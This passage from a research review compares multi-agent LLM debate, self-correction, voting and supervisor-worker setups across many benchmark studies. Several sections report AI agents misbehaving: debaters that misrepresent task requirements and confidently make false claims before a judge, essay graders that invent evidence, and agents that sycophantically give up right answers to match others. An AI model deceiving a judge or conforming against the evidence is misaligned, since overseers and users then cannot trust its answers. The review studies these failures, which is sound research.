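Voting doesn't explain most of Qwen's improvement on GSM-Hard either. In round 1, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7 percent of the problems, so no vote on the first answers could have scored higher than that. At least 21 of the 35 points that self-correction gained over a single answer must therefore have come from revision. Revision may have helped because the first prompt limits the model to four lines, while the printed revision prompt has no limit. The result also weakens the evidence from debates in which every agent starts out wrong, since agents that never communicate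 can recover too.

Debate had its worst result with Ministral on GSM-Hard. Ministral's teams scored 27.7 percent in round 1, 18.3 percent after the first exchange and 20.7 percent at the end, while self-correction reached 48.3 percent. In 100 cases, self-correction found the right answer and debate did not. More than half of those debates had started with a correct majority.

| Model | Right answers lost, GSM-Hard (%) | Wrong answers corrected, GSM-Hard (%) | Right answers lost, MMLU-Hard (%) | Wrong answers corrected, MMLU-Hard (%) |
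|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 18.8 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 8.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.0 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 17.7 |

Ministral thus lost most of its right answers in mathematics, but not on MMLU-Hard. In an earlier MMLU-Hard run, accuracy in debate was only 40.7 percent because a limit of 350 tokens per answer cut off 82 percent of the agents' last-round answers before the final line. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose to 62.0 percent. The GSM-Hard runs kept the 350-token limit, but fewer than 1 percent of their answers were unreadable, so cut-off answers do not explain the loss in mathematics.

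Bertalanič and Fortuna also measure how often at least one agent gives the right answer but the team chooses another. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent gave the right answer on 53.0 percent of the problems, but the team chose it on 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. The gap was 24.3 points for Llama on MMLU-Hard and 5.7 points for Qwen on GSM-Hard. They interpret these gaps as correct knowledge that the team discards.

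That interpretation is doubtful for multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94 percent of the time. The gap for Llama on MMLU-Hard was also larger under self-correction, at 41.7 points, even though self-correction was more accurate. Isolated agents give a wider range of answers, so the right one is more often among them, even if no agent has a good reason for it.

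A single agent did well on some tasks when it was prompted to check its work and allowed ten times the usual output. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent prompted this way scored 66.7 percent using 619 tokens, six points more than debate, which used 17,401. It scored only 43.5 percent on GSM-Hard, so repeated revision and voting justified their extra tokens there, although discussion did not.

These results come from small models, and the differences between debate and self-correction for Llama are not statistically significant. Cutting each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens may remove the step that another agent needs to check. The single-answer baseline has no vote, so the gap between it and debate overstates the value of discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried only one team size and one revision prompt.

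They ran two smaller tests with other models. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6 percent and self-correction 63.0 percent. The other test used Qwen3-8B, set to write out long reasoning before answering. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0 percent, against 86.0 percent for a vote on the first answers and 87.0 percent for self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate scored a point less than the vote. The MMLU-Hard lead of three or four questions out of 100 is weak evidence, but it suggests that results from older small models may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

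### Mixed models

Different models should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Du and colleagues tested a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 school mathematics problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17. On one problem about an interrupted download, ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT reached the correct answer of 160.

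Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams, each with five copies of two models. On GSM-Hard, a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0 percent in debate and 50.0 percent with self-correction. Debates among copies of a single model scored 39.3 percent for Llama and 20.7 percent for Ministral. On MMLU-Hard, however, the Llama and Ministral team did worse in debate than with self-correction (48.0 against 54.5 percent). A team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 percent on GSM-Hard, while Qwen debating its own copies scored 58.8 percent. Each of these results comes from a single run of 100 questions.

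Chen and colleagues present a stronger case for debate. They had pairs of models look for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. In their collaborative protocol, each debater supplies missing evidence, accepts the other's correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. Software checks that quotations match the source exactly, and a judge decides. The models debate only if they disagree at the outset.

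The scores are F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 on average over ten runs, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 with the collaborative protocol and 82.1 with a protocol that aims for consensus. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a much weaker Mistral model, the collaborative score was 79.4, lower than the 81.0 GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

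Chen and colleagues also matched the budgets. At about 14,700 tokens per question, collaborative debate beat self-consistency with 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote between the two models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. This is evidence that discussion can improve on voting, but the gain may be small. Collaborative debate scored 86.3 in a single run without random sampling, but it averaged 83.5 over ten runs, only about 1.5 points above the vote.

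F2 is also a lenient measure. If 60 percent of the answers contained mistakes, a program that flagged every answer would score 88. On F1, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally, the collaborative and consensus protocols scored almost the same in the single run, 76.3 and 76.1.

The advantage was smaller or less certain on other tasks. With 16 calls per question on GSM8K, collaborative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.6 percent and Qwen alone 90.8 percent. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with 30 problems, the pair scored 20.0 percent and Qwen alone 13.3 percent, a difference of two problems. With four or eight calls, the pair scored lower than Qwen alone.

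### Assigned roles and selected messages

Giving copies of one model different roles is another way to make them differ. Du and colleagues instructed their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1 to 74.2 percent. Zhang, Kim and colleagues instead chose the best model for each role, separately for every question. Before the debate, each model wrote a trial contribution for each role. All the models scored all the contributions, and the model with the highest average score for a role got that role.

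On GPQA, the new procedure raised the accuracy of the affirmative-negative-judge protocol to 59.2 percent. Using the best single model in all three roles gave 54.2 percent, and three random assignments gave between 50.7 and 55.6 percent. In a protocol whose roles are different reasoning methods, the procedure scored 66.3 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the best single model.

However, the selection takes a lot of computation. With three models and three roles, it requires nine trial contributions and 27 scores before the debate begins. It also filters out bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the models gave a low score to a contribution with a reasoning error and chose a correct one for the affirmative role. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking a good answer before the debate. A fair comparison would use the same scores to choose an answer without any debate.

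Nguyen and colleagues change only what the agents read. After each round, an additional model selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the harness passes these on unchanged. If two agents answer A and one answers B, for example, the agents that chose A read only the argument for B, which they have not considered yet. Each agent also sees the result of the last vote and the probability the model assigned to each answer while writing it.

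This procedure raised average accuracy over the four models and six benchmarks from 62.1 to 66.3 percent, three points above majority voting. It beat the vote on average for each model, though by only one point for Falcon3-7B. Debate with filtering needs more model calls than a vote on the first answers, so part of the lead may come from extra computation.

The order in which an agent reads the answers affects accuracy. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues used an answer key to place the agents with correct answers last, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose by 22.8 points on both a logic task and a geometry task, and that of GPT-4o-mini rose by 3 to 4 points. No answer key is available in practice, so their usable method puts the agent whose answer has the most support last. It gained 8.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B on the logic task and 2.0 points with GPT-4o-mini. The large effect of order is a problem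 for any experiment that uses a single fixed order, including *The Cost of Consensus*, which lists the most confident agents first.

### Decision rules, more agents and more rounds

A debate also needs a rule for when it ends and which answer wins. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules and kept everything else the same. Under the four voting rules, agents discuss several solutions for at least three rounds and then vote. Under the three consensus rules, they work on one shared solution until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree. Each debate had three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3 (2024).

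With the 8-billion-parameter version, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on average on three reasoning benchmarks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge benchmarks. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge. But nearly all of voting's advantage came from two of the reasoning benchmarks, and on the third, StrategyQA, the difference was only 0.2 points.

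The largest difference came from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, where voting averaged 54.8 percent and consensus 28.4 percent. The small model had trouble following the instructions on this set, both under consensus and when it answered alone. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them, and with it the large gain from voting disappeared. That version also beat a single chain-of-thought answer in only a few cases. The advice to use voting for reasoning is therefore based partly on one small model's trouble with instructions.

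Approval voting is a rule that lets agents support as many answers as they like. The agents supported so many that 59 percent of the debates ended without a decision.

Adding agents has improved accuracy more reliably than adding rounds. In the arithmetic experiments of Du and colleagues, accuracy rose with the number of agents and the number of rounds, but levelled off after four rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues varied each from one to ten on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump in the tenth round. They compare the benefit of more agents to that of self-consistency, which also improves with more samples but involves no discussion.

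Similar agents soon add little, however. Nguyen and colleagues express this with a formula for the effective number of independent answers. If *N* answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than two. The formula describes the average of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes between answers.

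In *The Cost of Consensus*, reading more answers did not help either. Qwen agents that read two randomly chosen answers in each round scored 59.7 percent on GSM-Hard, while those that read all nine scored 58.8 percent and used more than twice as many tokens.

Kaesberg and colleagues had more success when they restricted communication. In their standard debate, the first agent proposes a solution and the others often only refine it. When every agent had to write its own solution first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. Under voting rules, it rose by 7.4 points when the agents also had no discussion and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

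Kaesberg and colleagues link these gains to more varied answers, but variety alone is not enough to produce them. Prompts that told agents to be critical made the answers as varied as the restricted debate did, yet raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

### Debate before a judge

Experiments on debate before a judge have also given mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reported settings in which debate helped a weaker model judge stronger models' answers. Chen and colleagues cite both as evidence that competition between debaters can be informative.

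Their own later experiments adapted the protocols of Khan and Kenton to detecting GPT-4's mistakes, and competitive debate performed poorly. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B debated with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the F2 score was 62.1, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. With DeepSeek-R1 as the second debater, the score was 24.9 in a single run. The judge missed many more mistakes than either model had missed alone. In the transcripts, debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and confidently made false claims.

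The choice of judge may explain the disagreement with the earlier studies. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge had not read the story, so even a biased debater could give it new information. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a copy of the first debater, which could therefore give it little new information.

Competitive debate also forces one side to defend a wrong answer even when both models were right at the start. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this by cancelling the debate whenever the two models agreed. Scores improved but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models. Replacing the judge changed the average score by 22.9 points in competitive debate and by 0.03 points in collaborative debate.

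## What changes in the agents during a debate

A group's final score can stay the same while many of its answers change. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that read one another's reasoning with groups that only answered a second time. Both methods scored 77.35 percent, but reading the reasoning turned the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

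To see what happened in between, a researcher has to record each agent's answer, stated agreement with the others and stated confidence at every turn, along with the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers where the software reveals them. One of these can change while another stays the same. In the ticket example, B could write that A makes a good point and still answer £39.60. The probability B assigns to that answer could also drop from 95 to 60 percent without the answer changing.

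The records should also help to distinguish reconsideration from conformity. If B changes its answer because A's working exposes a mistake, the change should depend on the content of that working, whereas if B is conforming, it should depend mainly on how many agents hold the other answer.

### Being asked again

Hao and colleagues measured how often agents change their answers just because they have to answer again. They had five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, separately answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: seeing no other agent's answer, seeing only the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

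| What the agent saw | Answers changed (%) | Accuracy of single agents (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Nothing from the others | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| The others' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

The vote and the tokens cover all 4,900 questions, and the other columns cover only those with disagreement.

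More than a third of the answers changed even when the agents read nothing from one another. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw the others' answers, 55 percent also changed when the same agent saw none, though not always to the same option. This control therefore supports attributing only 45 percent of those changes to the other agents. The loss rates of 7 to 70 percent in *The Cost of Consensus* do not isolate the other agents' influence, because they include every right answer that an agent dropped, whatever the cause.

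The wording of the request also affected how often agents changed their answers. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, they changed 8.8 percent of their answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7 percent after an explicit request to reconsider.

Hao and colleagues say an agent shows strict conformity if it keeps its answer when asked again alone but adopts another agent's answer when it sees the others' answers without reasons. This happened in 960 cases, or 29.3 percent of those in which the agent had kept its answer alone. Agents corrected a wrong answer in 349 of these cases, gave up a right answer in 295 and switched from one wrong answer to another in 316. Even the corrections look like conformity, because the agents had no arguments to weigh. But an answer without reasons can also draw an agent's attention to an option that it dismissed too quickly. Some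 of the changes may be chance, since an agent that keeps its answer once might not keep it every time.

Another 487 answers changed only when the agent read the others' reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. So even here, where reconsideration should be easiest to find, the arguments persuaded agents without making them correct more often. However, this group may contain the harder cases, because it excludes agents that had already corrected themselves alone or after seeing an answer without reasoning.

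Right answers did have some advantage after Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many other agents supported each agent's first answer. When agents read the others' reasoning, 40.4 percent of wrong agents that saw a right answer adopted it, while 32.1 percent of right agents adopted a wrong one. Debate needs this kind of bias, which the urn model lacks. But the advantage was about as large when agents saw only bare answers (33.1 against 24.4 percent), so the reasoning did not create it. Some wrong agents kept their answer when asked again alone, and nearly half of these had no right answer to read from the other agents.

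The exact rates apply only to GPT-4o. When asked again alone on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74.1 percent.

### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from before 2025. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups. The losses ranged from 0.8 to 8.0 points, with the largest in a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, though some are within the margin of error. Debate also lowered accuracy in seven groups on MMLU and four on GSM8K, and raised it in the others.

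The type of question may explain the difference. Agents can check each other's arithmetic, but on some commonsense questions they can make a plausible case for several answers. For example, one CommonSenseQA question is about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include wearing out, falling apart and disintegrating.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like conformity, but it may have other explanations. An agent alone with the right answer may have reached it by luck and might have dropped it if asked again by itself, which Wynn and colleagues did not test. An answer that two capable agents reject is also often wrong, so an agent can reasonably treat their disagreement as evidence.

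Wynn and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers by using a prompt that offered one point for every right answer and told the agents to maximise their points. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Hao and colleagues made agents resist one another's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. This prevented agents from correcting wrong answers as well as from abandoning right ones, and it did not measurably improve accuracy.

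Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, describe such losses as sycophancy, a term researchers usually apply to models that agree too readily with users. They introduce a "disagreement collapse rate", the share of debates that end without all the agents on the right answer, counting only debates where the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. For two copies of Llama 3.3-70B, the rate was 86.4 percent on CommonSenseQA and 62.1 percent on MMLU-Pro. For three copies, it was 49.4 and 36.6 percent.

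Despite its name, the measure also counts debates in which an agent keeps the right answer and its partner refuses to accept it, so a high rate could come from conformity or from stubbornness. Yao and colleagues got more direct evidence by writing prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that insists on its own reasoning to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. In debates without a judge, groups of only strong peacemakers did worst and the best groups combined both types, possibly because a group needs some agents that hold on to right answers and others that are willing to adopt them.

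### Overturning a wrong majority

The experiments in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* used logic puzzles, which have only one solution and allow researchers to follow a debate step by step. Each puzzle has several characters who make statements about one another. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Each agent first assigns a role to every character. The agents then discuss the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent may revise the role it gave that character.

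The share of puzzles the groups solved rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. However, the experiments did not include agents that went through the characters one by one without discussion, so part of the improvement may come from working through the puzzle again more slowly rather than from the discussion.

A regression on 745 observations estimated how much each feature of a debate contributed to final accuracy with the others held constant. The accuracy of the first answers was the strongest predictor. Groups that got ten points more of the roles right at the start finished about six points higher. Starting without a clear majority added 8.5 points, perhaps because there was no dominant wrong view to overcome. An additional agent added 6.6 points, but the experimenters had enlarged the group by adding the strongest model, so the gain may come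 from that model's ability rather than the group's size. A second pass through the characters, visible confidence scores and a different order of discussion had no significant effect.

When agents started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role in 34.4 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 percent of cases in one of its groups. Such reversals were rare, but they had the strongest positive link to final accuracy of any type of change. They are also among the clearest signs of reconsideration, because an agent that leaves the majority is not conforming to it, although it may have found the mistake by itself.

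The experimenters also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound each argument was. Agents that followed the sound arguments ended with the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. Agents that did not were right less than 55 percent of the time, except in one model. This suggests that good reasons mattered, but the measure is partly circular. A judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right role higher, so agents that follow those arguments will usually be right.

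### Stated disagreement and the answer an agent holds

Agents can also disagree at length without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) examined this with much newer models and 50 opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with fixed answer options. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some were three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and mixed groups combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers.

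Each agent first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The agents then replied to one another for four turns in groups of two and five turns in groups of three. With each reply, an agent also gave its current option and position and rated its agreement with the message it was answering, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The other agents received only the reply.

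Qian varied the tone from turn to turn. In friendly turns, an agent was told to look for common ground. In hostile turns, it was told to search for weaknesses and to agree only if convinced. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone.

| Group | Strong agreement, friendly (%) | Strong agreement, neutral (%) | Strong agreement, hostile (%) | Final option same as first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 94.6 |
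| Two agents, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 92.2 |
| Two agents, mixed | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 94.5 |
| Three agents, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 | 95.8 |
| Three agents, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 96.3 |
| Three agents, mixed | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 96.6 |

Hostile instructions reduced strong agreement to less than a fifth of replies, but agents kept their first option in more than nine out of ten comparisons. They reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Under hostile instructions, pairs of copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement. They expressed qualified disagreement in 12.0 percent of replies, while pairs of different models did so in 43.7 percent. The wording of the replies largely matched the agents' labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw neither the labels nor the instructions, gave the same rating as the agents for 82 to 92 percent of the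 replies it judged.

In two-agent debates, agents switched options in only 4 to 5 percent of the turns that Qian compared. Many of the switches came with an explicit concession. When an agent strongly agreed with a message in which the other agent had disagreed with it, it switched in every case among the GPT-5.6 models and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed pairs. If it continued to disagree, it almost never switched. But the agent wrote its reply, label and option together, and the prompt required the option to be consistent with the reply, so these results don't prove that the concession caused the switch.

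In one of these concessions, Terra first answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue" because a sexual orientation needs neither approval nor disapproval. Inkling objected that the survey question is about people and their relationships, and that Terra's choice could sound evasive. Terra accepted this and switched to "morally acceptable". This looks like reconsideration, since Inkling supplied a point missing from Terra's first answer. Qian suspects that such cases are rare because all the agents have the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools.

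Since these questions have no correct answer, the experiment cannot show whether agents were right to keep their opinions or whether a change was an improvement. It may also make agents seem more stubborn than they are. The high rates of agreement under neutral instructions suggest that many of them agreed from the start. In one debate, both agents began by completely disagreeing that university matters more for boys than for girls. They argued about whether university education is a fundamental right, and Inkling conceded that it isn't, but neither had a reason to change its answer. Hao and colleagues studied only questions with initial disagreement, which may be one reason their agents changed so much more often.

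Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, instead reports a strong tendency towards consensus. Two copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B, one prompted as an evidence-driven analyst and the other as a values-focused ethicist, debated 362 topics from an online forum. The sentence embeddings of their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, out of a maximum of 1. But two texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions, so these scores are weak evidence of agreement.

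### Confidence and token probabilities

Reza also had the agents rate their own confidence, mental effort and discomfort at changing their views. The analyst and the ethicist both reported an average confidence of about 0.85. The analyst reported more effort, but a model could give that answer simply because it suits the character.

In another experiment, two contrarian agents ended with more similar positions when the moderator tried to build consensus than when it stayed neutral. Their reported confidence and effort did not change. The moderator may have changed what the agents wrote without affecting their confidence, or the ratings may not track anything inside the model. Reza describes the ratings as proxies. Determining whether self-reports reflect internal states requires direct tests of introspection.

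Qian measured token probabilities, which do not rely on an agent's description of itself, for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling in the two-agent mixed debates. Before a turn, Qian asked the model in a separate request to choose a survey option by giving a single letter, and recorded the probability of each letter. On average, the probability of the option Qwen already held was 92.1 percent before one of its turns and 95.5 percent before the next. For Inkling, the averages were 96.3 and 96.9 percent. Disagreement from the partner made little difference.

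The probabilities had changed far more at the start of the debate. Before Qwen had seen any answers, it assigned a probability of 45.9 percent to the option it later chose. This rose to 93.0 percent once its own answer was in the prompt. Qian attributes the jump to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate. The later stability may therefore partly reflect a tendency to repeat what is already in the prompt.

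A second test showed a subtler change. Each model rated its own earlier paragraph from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after reading its partner's message and once after reading filler text of about the same length. When the partner had disagreed and the agent disagreed in return, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the message. Inkling's averages were 6.97 and 6.84. The two prompts differed only in whether they contained the message or the filler, so the message caused Qwen's lower rating. Qwen may have reconsidered its reasons while keeping its conclusion, but a general tendency to soften after any criticism would produce the same result.

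Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of poor reasoning in token probabilities. In *The Confident Liar*, two GPT-4o-mini agents debated the quality of essays. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor challenged its reading of the essay. GPT-5 mini graded their reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or a serious contradiction.

Keramati and colleagues then tested whether token probabilities could identify the flagged responses. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen flagged response as more likely to be faulty than a randomly chosen unflagged one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. Token probabilities also correlated more strongly with the grades for the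 Constructor (0.335 on average) than with those for the Auditor (0.177).

These figures are probably too optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures, such as the average, spread and trend of the probabilities in different parts of a response, and reported the strongest results. The figures also measure agreement with another model's judgement, not with the correct essay score, and come from a single type of task.

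The Auditor's figure may be lower because token probabilities depend on how predictable the wording is. A critic can attack an essay in many ways, so even sound criticism may contain improbable words. Even a perfect AUROC would not show that the agents introspect, because the researchers read the probabilities and the agents report nothing about them.

### Rerunning a debate with one message changed

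A transcript shows what came before an agent's change of answer but not what caused it. Researchers can investigate the cause by returning to an earlier point in a recorded debate, altering one message and letting the agents continue from there. *Introspecter*, an open-source platform from 2026, supports such replays. Users can mark where they suspect a debate went wrong, change an agent's state there and simulate the rest of the debate.

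Suppose B switched from £39.60 to £40 after A and C both argued for £40. A researcher could rerun the debate with the reasons deleted from A's and C's messages, leaving only their answers. If B still switches, the switch did not depend on their reasons, which would suggest conformity. The researcher could then restore A's reasons and change C's answer to £39.60. If B now keeps its answer, C's support for £40 mattered. The researcher would need to run the original debate and both altered versions many times, because random sampling alone could change the outcome.

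In a related experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of the four other agents gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6 percent when none of them did, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. Most of the improvement came between one and two, when the right answer was no longer in the minority. This looks like conformity, because one right answer should have been enough if agents could reliably recognise it.

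Qian altered single messages in the mixed two-agent debates by privately instructing one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The agent that received the message then expressed qualified disagreement in 76.0 percent of its replies, compared with 25.7 percent in the original debates. But it changed its option in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent originally. Qwen's rating of its own earlier position fell to 5.54 instead of 6.26. These agents evidently did not give in to one determined opponent, although Qian did not test them against a majority. The opponent's arguments may also have been weak, since it often had to attack a conclusion it had previously supported.

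## Experiments with supervisor and worker agents

Agents in a debate can only persuade one another, but a supervisor can also reject an answer and order a new attempt. An error may therefore be corrected even if only one agent recognises it.

### The control loop

Suppose a user asks which of three companies had the fastest revenue growth in 2025. A supervisor might proceed as follows:

1. It divides the task into three searches, one for each company.
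2. It writes an instruction for each worker: find the revenue for 2024 and 2025 in the annual reports, and quote the passages that contain the figures.
3. The workers search, and the harness copies their reports into the supervisor's prompt.
4. The supervisor accepts each report, sends it back with a correction or gives the job to another worker.
5. It combines the accepted reports into an answer.

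Worker A reports a rise from €500 million to €540 million (8 percent), and worker C a rise from €300 million to €330 million (10 percent). Worker B reports a fall from €800 million to €230 million. The supervisor notices that B's second quotation covers only the fourth quarter and sends the report back. B then finds the full-year figure of €920 million, a rise of 15 percent, and the supervisor correctly names B's company. If the supervisor had accepted B's first report, it would have named C's company.

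Now suppose the supervisor mistakenly writes 2023 and 2024 in its instructions. All three workers return accurate figures for the wrong years, and the supervisor finds nothing wrong when it compares their reports with its instructions. The workers can't notice the mistake either, because their prompts don't include the user's question.

*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Amazon in which the supervisor sends messages using one of its tools. The supervisor names a recipient and writes the content, and the harness delivers it. The supervisor can write to several workers at once but has to wait for their replies before it continues.

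### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested supervised groups against other arrangements in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. All the tasks require several steps and the use of tools, such as a search engine. There were five architectures:

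- Single agent: one agent does everything, with one message history.
- Independent: three agents work without communicating, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralized: a supervisor directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: a supervisor directs the workers, who can also write to one another.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from it with a supervisor and with independent agents.

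| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Change with supervisor (%) | Change with independent agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across websites) | 31.8 | +0.2 | −35 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2 | −11 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | −3.1 | −14.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | −19.2 | +1.7 |
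| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −50.3 | −70.0 |

A supervisor greatly improved performance on one benchmark, seriously hurt it on another and made little difference on three. Debate did better than supervision on Workbench (66.4 against 62.1 percent) and slightly worse on Finance-Agent (60.9 against 63.1 percent). Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the score for any one model and architecture on these benchmarks has a margin of error of about 20 points.

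Their account of how they matched budgets is inconsistent. They write that all systems used the same total number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, and had the same maximum number of iterations. But their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the workers in a supervised group up to 45 (three workers, five rounds, three iterations each). Supervised groups took 27.7 turns on average and single agents 7.2. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that supervised groups used about three times as many tokens. Part of the gain on Finance-Agent could therefore come from extra computation.

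Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it only weakly. In their regression, the rule corresponds to an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. Its p-value is 0.004 in the ordinary analysis but 0.105 after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The term they cite as still significant after the correction is the single agent's score itself, which shows only that systems tend to do better where a single agent does well.

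The regression picked the best architecture for 87 percent of the held-out configurations. It did worse with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. For each, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best. A supervisor did raise these models' success rates, by 3, 8 and 14 points.

### Independent parts and sequences

Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite results on Finance-Agent and PlanCraft to how well the tasks divide into separate parts. For a question about a merger, one worker can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results to begin, and the supervisor only has to combine three short reports. A single agent made these searches one after another and covered less material.

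In PlanCraft, a single agent that had to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. In a supervised group, one worker looked up the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate workers saved no work, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

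Handovers also cause problems in longer sequences. Each step depends on the exact situation the previous step left, so the worker needs an accurate description of it. If each message has a 95 percent chance of including everything important, four handovers in a row all succeed only 81 percent of the time. When the parts of a task are independent, a poor report affects only one part, and the supervisor can ask for that part again.

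This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. Their complexity scores for Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are almost the same. The scores also partly reflect how much multi-agent groups struggled on each benchmark, so they aren't independent predictions. And SWE-bench Verified, which they describe as decomposable, showed a small loss.

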